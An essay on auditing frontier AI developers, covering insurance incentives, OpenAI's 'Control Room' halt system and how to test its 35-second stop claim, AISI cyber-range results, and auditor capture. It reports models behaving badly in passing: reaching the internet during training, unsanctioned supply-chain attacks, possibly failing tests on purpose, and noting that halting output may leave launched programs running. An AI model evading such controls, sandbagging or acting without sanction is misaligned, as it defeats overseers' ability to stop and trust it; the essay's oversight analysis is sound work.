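Set tasks get a "poor" for chosen samples because the contract determines what the evaluator examines. In the Hugging Face investigation, for example, OpenAI chose which period the outside investigators could study. Embedded assessors do a little better. METR can set its own priorities within one OpenAI training run, but Apollo Research complained that the company had narrowed its pilot.

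### Why an insurer might check the wrong things

AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from the start-up AI Underwriting Company, links certification to insurance. An insurer has a reason to want accurate audits. It also collects claims records, so over the years it could learn which safety practices reduce losses. None of the other designs routinely produces that information.

The weakness is that insurance policies have limits. Suppose that in any year a developer has a 10% chance of causing a $5 million loss and a 0.1% chance of causing a $50 billion catastrophe. If a policy pays at most $100 million, the expected figures are:

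| | Expected harm per year | Expected cost to the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |
| Catastrophe | $50 million | $0.1 million |

The catastrophe accounts for 99% of the expected harm but only 17% of the insurer's expected cost. A sensible insurer would therefore tell its auditors to concentrate on ordinary losses, such as leaked customer data or bad advice from a chatbot. This would help businesses that buy AI agents, but would do much less about the risks that make people want frontier audits.

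Unlike house fires in different cities, AI losses may also arrive together. Thousands of businesses may use the same model, and one fault could produce claims from all of them in the same week. An insurer could respond by excluding AI from its general policies. Brundage and colleagues, two of whom work for the AI Underwriting Company, want governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests for such exclusions. They also want public buyers to require frontier developers to hold explicit cover for AI risks. Both steps would create demand for audits, though a developer could still look for the insurer with the easiest standard.

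Insurance gives developers one strong reason to tell the truth, since an insurer can often refuse a claim if the developer lied on its application. But the insurer usually discovers the lie only after someone has been harmed, and refusing the claim may leave the victims without compensation.

### A halt order within 35 seconds

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, makes the precise, testable claim that the company can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

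The system that does this is called Control Room, and the Chinese news site 凤凰网 describes it in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). A monitoring model reads the reasoning and actions of the model in training, and can raise an alarm or pause the job. To stop a job, the monitor sends the job's identification number to Control Room. When the job next requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses if it does not. The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the software stores permissions briefly instead of checking them afresh at every request. If Control Room breaks down, the software refuses all requests.

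An auditor would have to settle what the claim means before testing it. OpenAI's *Control Room* counts the 35 seconds from "a decision to intervene", while the Chinese account counts from when the system receives the order. Those moments might be a second apart, or ten minutes apart if an engineer has to find the right job first. OpenAI also says the system connects every research job that uses a model. In the Chinese account, it covers all frontier research jobs and is still expanding to others. Models that serve customers have separate shutdown arrangements.

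The claim also covers only the last part of an emergency. If the monitor took 10 minutes to notice a problem and staff took 20 minutes to decide what to do, the 35 seconds would be about 2% of the total. The earlier steps have caused trouble before. Olivier (2026), in *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter*, reports that one alert at OpenAI did not lead to the expected stop. OpenAI can avoid the human delay in some cases, since a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. But stopping a model's output does not necessarily stop a program that the model has already started, so an auditor should check that such programs stop too.

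Three auditors with different powers would examine the claim like this:

| | Certificate auditor | Embedded assessor at OpenAI | Auditor assigned by a common fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor sees | The written procedure, training records and perhaps a demonstration | Whatever monitoring records, systems and staff the agreement covers | A full list of jobs, computing records and the system's own logs |
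| Who chooses the moment | The company, during an arranged visit | The assessor, within limits that OpenAI accepts | The auditor, by random draw and without warning |
| What the public learns | That the company's management system meets the standard | The result, after OpenAI has removed confidential details and perhaps delayed publication | The number of tests, the times and any failures, under rules the developer did not write |

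The last column describes an auditor who does not yet exist. The audit in the middle column is closer to happening, since METR has a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitors and could ask to include the halt system.

The timing of the test matters because of the stored permissions. Suppose the promised maximum delay is 35 seconds, but actual delays are spread evenly between 0 and 45 seconds. A company that knows when the permissions will expire can order the halt just before then and show the visitor a stop that takes two seconds. A test at a random moment has a 22% chance of exceeding 35 seconds, so ten such tests have a 92% chance of exposing the false claim.

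An auditor could run most of these tests on dummy jobs that print the time every second, so the company would not have to interrupt an expensive training run. A few tests should use real jobs, in case the system treats the dummies differently. If 59 random halts all finished in time, the auditor could be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of halts take too long. Getting that figure below 1% would take about 299 tests, which a computer could reasonably run over several months.

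The auditor would also need to switch off Control Room in a test environment to see whether jobs stop. They would then need to compare the list of connected jobs with records of computing power, because a job that nobody had connected would keep running after a halt order.

### Britain's test of two hacking models

A government tester can do high-quality work that few private evaluators could afford. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models attack simulated networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a small, weakly defended range. AISI reported that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps.

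AISI then built a much harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, the security firm SpecterOps helped build the range and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design. The work took five months. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy had no deliberate way in. The institute published its results on December 1:

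| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | None | 11 of 11 completed | 12 of 12 |
| Median time to success | | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost of using the model | | $429 | $168 |

Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before.

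These results establish an ability beyond reasonable doubt, because a model cannot fake breaking into a network that someone else built, whereas a developer can stage a demonstration or coach its staff. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, so we can be 95% confident that its success rate on this range is at least about 78%. A failure is much weaker evidence that a model lacks the ability. AISI acknowledged that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions, and a model might also fail on purpose.

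The test left out a good deal, as the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explain:

| Condition of the test | What remains unknown |
|---|---|
| AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards | How much help the public version would give an attacker |
| No security team watched the network | Whether defenders would notice and stop the attack |
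| A setup error gave the models extra access at the start, though no passwords | Whether they could break in from outside |
| The network was small, with no cloud systems or real users | How they would do in a large company, which has more ways in but also more to search |
| AISI tested only OpenAI's models | How other developers' models compare |

Some of these limits suit the purpose. Safeguards can fail or thieves can steal a model, so the government needs to know what the model could do without safeguards. Extra access at the start makes the result less impressive, but real attackers often begin with a stolen password or an infected laptop. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in its next version.

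The result also helped with the problem of drifting thresholds. Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model can reach the "Critical" level for hacking by devising and carrying out a new attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that outside experts thought OpenAI's misbehaving models might already have reached this level. OpenAI gave both GPT-6.2 models the Critical rating in November, and AISI's results support that rating for GPT-6.2 Astra, so the public no longer depends only on the company's reading of its own rule.

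But the framework commits OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The public therefore most needs to know whether those safeguards are good enough, and Zero Energy cannot establish that. OpenAI told the Guardian that it tightened them after AISI tested the model. It also offers a more permissive version of the model to approved security specialists through a programme called Daybreak, so a full audit would also have to examine who gets approved.

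State testers can study both what models can do and what they do without being asked. In September, the AI Security Institute reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Such attacks reach a target through software it depends on. This finding is closer to evidence about the model's ordinary conduct, although a model may recognise a simulation. It would not show how OpenAI's staff respond when a monitor reports such an attack, which an embedded assessor is better placed to find out.

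### Too few qualified auditors

Hardly anyone can both understand a frontier model and audit a company, and developers can pay those people far more than audit firms can. If governments required audits before there were enough auditors, inexperienced firms would probably do the work by following checklists.

The number of auditors needed is manageable because there are so few developers. METR's study of Anthropic's research pace took about two and a half people eleven weeks, or 27.5 person-weeks. Suppose auditors answered ten questions of that size at each of five developers, twice a year. That would be 100 studies and 2,750 person-weeks, or about 60 people working 46 weeks a year. Doubling that to allow for managers, training and repeat audits gives 120 people, fewer than many law firms employ.

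Governments also have more capacity than critics sometimes suppose. The AI Security Institute studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years, although many of these studies were presumably much narrower than a company audit.

No single auditor needs every kind of expertise. AISI used SpecterOps's expertise for Zero Energy, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that audit groups form consortia or hire subcontractors. They also propose an accreditation programme with several tiers and separate endorsements for specialities, so that an expert in computer security could qualify without knowing any biology. This would help with narrow questions, but someone still has to judge how a weak monitor, a capable model and a hurried management might combine, which takes experience that an audit group can't get by hiring someone for a week.

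### The security of secrets

Every outsider with access to a frontier model is another person whom a spy could bribe or whose laptop a thief could steal. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, take this objection seriously. After three workshops and other consultations, involving 39 experts in all, they identified seven dangers:

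- Someone steals the model.
- Someone reconstructs its abilities without stealing it.
- Someone tampers with it.
- Someone learns how to get around its safeguards.
- An evaluator exposes information by accident.
- A thief obtains an evaluator's passwords.
- An evaluator's access continues after the work has ended.

Hurel and colleagues consider six types of evaluator access, from sending a model questions to inspecting its internals or the computers that run it, and rate each danger separately for each type. Developers and evaluators can then choose precautions suited to the type of access, such as access that expires automatically or covers only what the task requires. Google supported the study, and developers have an interest in describing access as dangerous, but the researchers do not conclude that evaluators should be denied access.

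That answers much of the objection, because auditors can check many important claims without seeing the most valuable secrets. An auditor checking whether a job stops within 35 seconds needs clocks, logs and a list of jobs, but no copy of the model. For more sensitive matters, Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of the audit team read the material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest using AI to summarise information too sensitive to share, though the auditor would need a way to check that the summary had left nothing out.

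Secure access still leaves readers unable to see the evidence. Even if a second auditor confirmed conclusions like those METR reached at Anthropic, readers would have to trust both auditors. That is better than trusting one, especially if neither auditor had chosen the other.

Testing can also create dangers. AISI has reported unsanctioned behaviour by agents during one of its routine cyber tests, and on October 1 it described changes to the security of its evaluations and the work that remained. An outside tester that handles dangerous models therefore needs containment as good as a developer's, so a few well-equipped testers are safer than many poorly equipped ones.

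### Cost and delay

Zero Energy shows that building a test range costs more than running models on it. Twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra cost only about $2,000 at the median price, but the range took five months to build, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it. A tester therefore has to keep building new ranges and cannot spread the cost of each one over many years, as a laboratory can with a microscope.

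Even so, Koivula and Tlaie's figures for a common fund show that the expense is small for the companies concerned. A small developer would find the same fee much harder to pay, which is a good reason to base contributions on spending and limit full audits to frontier developers.

Delay is the more serious worry, because a developer that waits even a month may lose customers to one that does not. But the testing itself can be quick if the tester has prepared. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, and OpenAI published its own safety documentation for the model on November 17. AISI's results appeared two weeks later, too late for anyone who wanted them before deciding whether to use the model.

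Much of an audit can also happen before the model is ready. Control Room, for instance, does not depend on any particular model, so an auditor could test it months ahead and repeat only a few checks before a release. Developers will have to write down more of the relevant information anyway. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documents should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI says it is still working towards full safety cases, which set out the evidence for a claim that a risk is acceptable. An auditor who received even the simpler documents early would not have to begin by asking how the company works.

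If a large risk remains unresolved on the planned release date, the audit should delay the release, because an audit design that can never delay a release also cannot keep a dangerous product off the market.

### Capture and political pressure

Embedded assessors eat lunch with the people they assess and depend on their help. They may start to see a missed deadline or a weak monitor the way the company's staff do, and they may hope for a job there. All of this can happen without a bribe and without the assessors noticing.

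Keeping assessors outside the developer would be a poor remedy, because they would miss the informal decisions that embedded assessors can see. Rotating assessors is better, but each newcomer needs time to learn the developer's systems. If that takes a month, it uses up a quarter of a four-month posting but only about 4% of a two-year one. An audit group could keep some people in place for two years and regularly send in a newcomer to judge the same evidence independently. If the newcomers were consistently harsher, the group would have a measurable sign of capture. Brundage and colleagues would also require a waiting period before anyone moved between the industry and an auditor, in either direction.

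A government tester depends on politicians, even though developers don't fund it. AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and a government that wants investment from AI companies may not welcome bad news about them. Hurel and colleagues recount that in 2025 the US government refocused its testing body, CAISI, on national security. CAISI's work now includes looking for hidden weaknesses and malign foreign influence in adversaries' AI. That work is worthwhile, but the refocusing shows that a government can change what a tester looks for without altering any results.

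Government agencies have also tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a simulated attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. The agencies did not need the developer's permission, which is an advantage of testing open models. But if a tester examined foreign companies much more thoroughly than domestic ones, its published results could be misleading even if every number was correct.

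The best protection is to let more than one body test the same model. A minister can pressure AISI, but would find it harder to pressure a foreign institute and a private auditor as well. A law could also specify which developers the tester must examine and require the tester to publish at least a short result for each. Politicians could still cut the tester's budget, but everyone would see which tests had not taken place.

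Some of the pressure comes from the power to block a release, which gives developers a reason to contest each result. According to CSO Online's *OpenAI responds to White House executive order on AI governance* (2026), OpenAI proposed in June that the most capable models undergo compulsory federal tests before release, but argued that regulators should not decide whether companies may deploy them. Separating the tester from the deployment decision is sensible, but leaving that decision to the developer is not, because a government could then learn of an urgent danger and have no power to act on it.

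### False reassurance

An audit could make people less safe even if it finds real faults. Suppose the developer fixes enough of them to cut the rate of serious failures by 30%, but hospitals and power companies use the model more because of the good report, raising its total use by 50%. Serious failures would rise by 5% (0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05), and more of them would happen where failure is dangerous. Politicians might also delay stricter laws because the companies had passed an audit.

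This objection is strong against certificates and badges, which give readers a favourable conclusion but omit the conditions it depends on. It is weaker against written findings such as METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, which readers are unlikely to mistake for a seal of approval.

More than a billion people already use AI, mostly because they find it useful and trust its developers' assurances, so the public would not assume the worst without an audit. An audit that contradicts those assurances can reduce false confidence, provided the auditor is as free to publish bad results as good ones.

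Careful wording will not prevent every misunderstanding. Some coverage of Zero Energy compared the fastest run, which took five hours, with the five months people spent building the range, as though human hackers had needed five months to break in. An auditor can at least put the main limitation where readers will see it. The summary of *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is two sentences long, and the second is a warning that the results do not apply when the safeguards are on.
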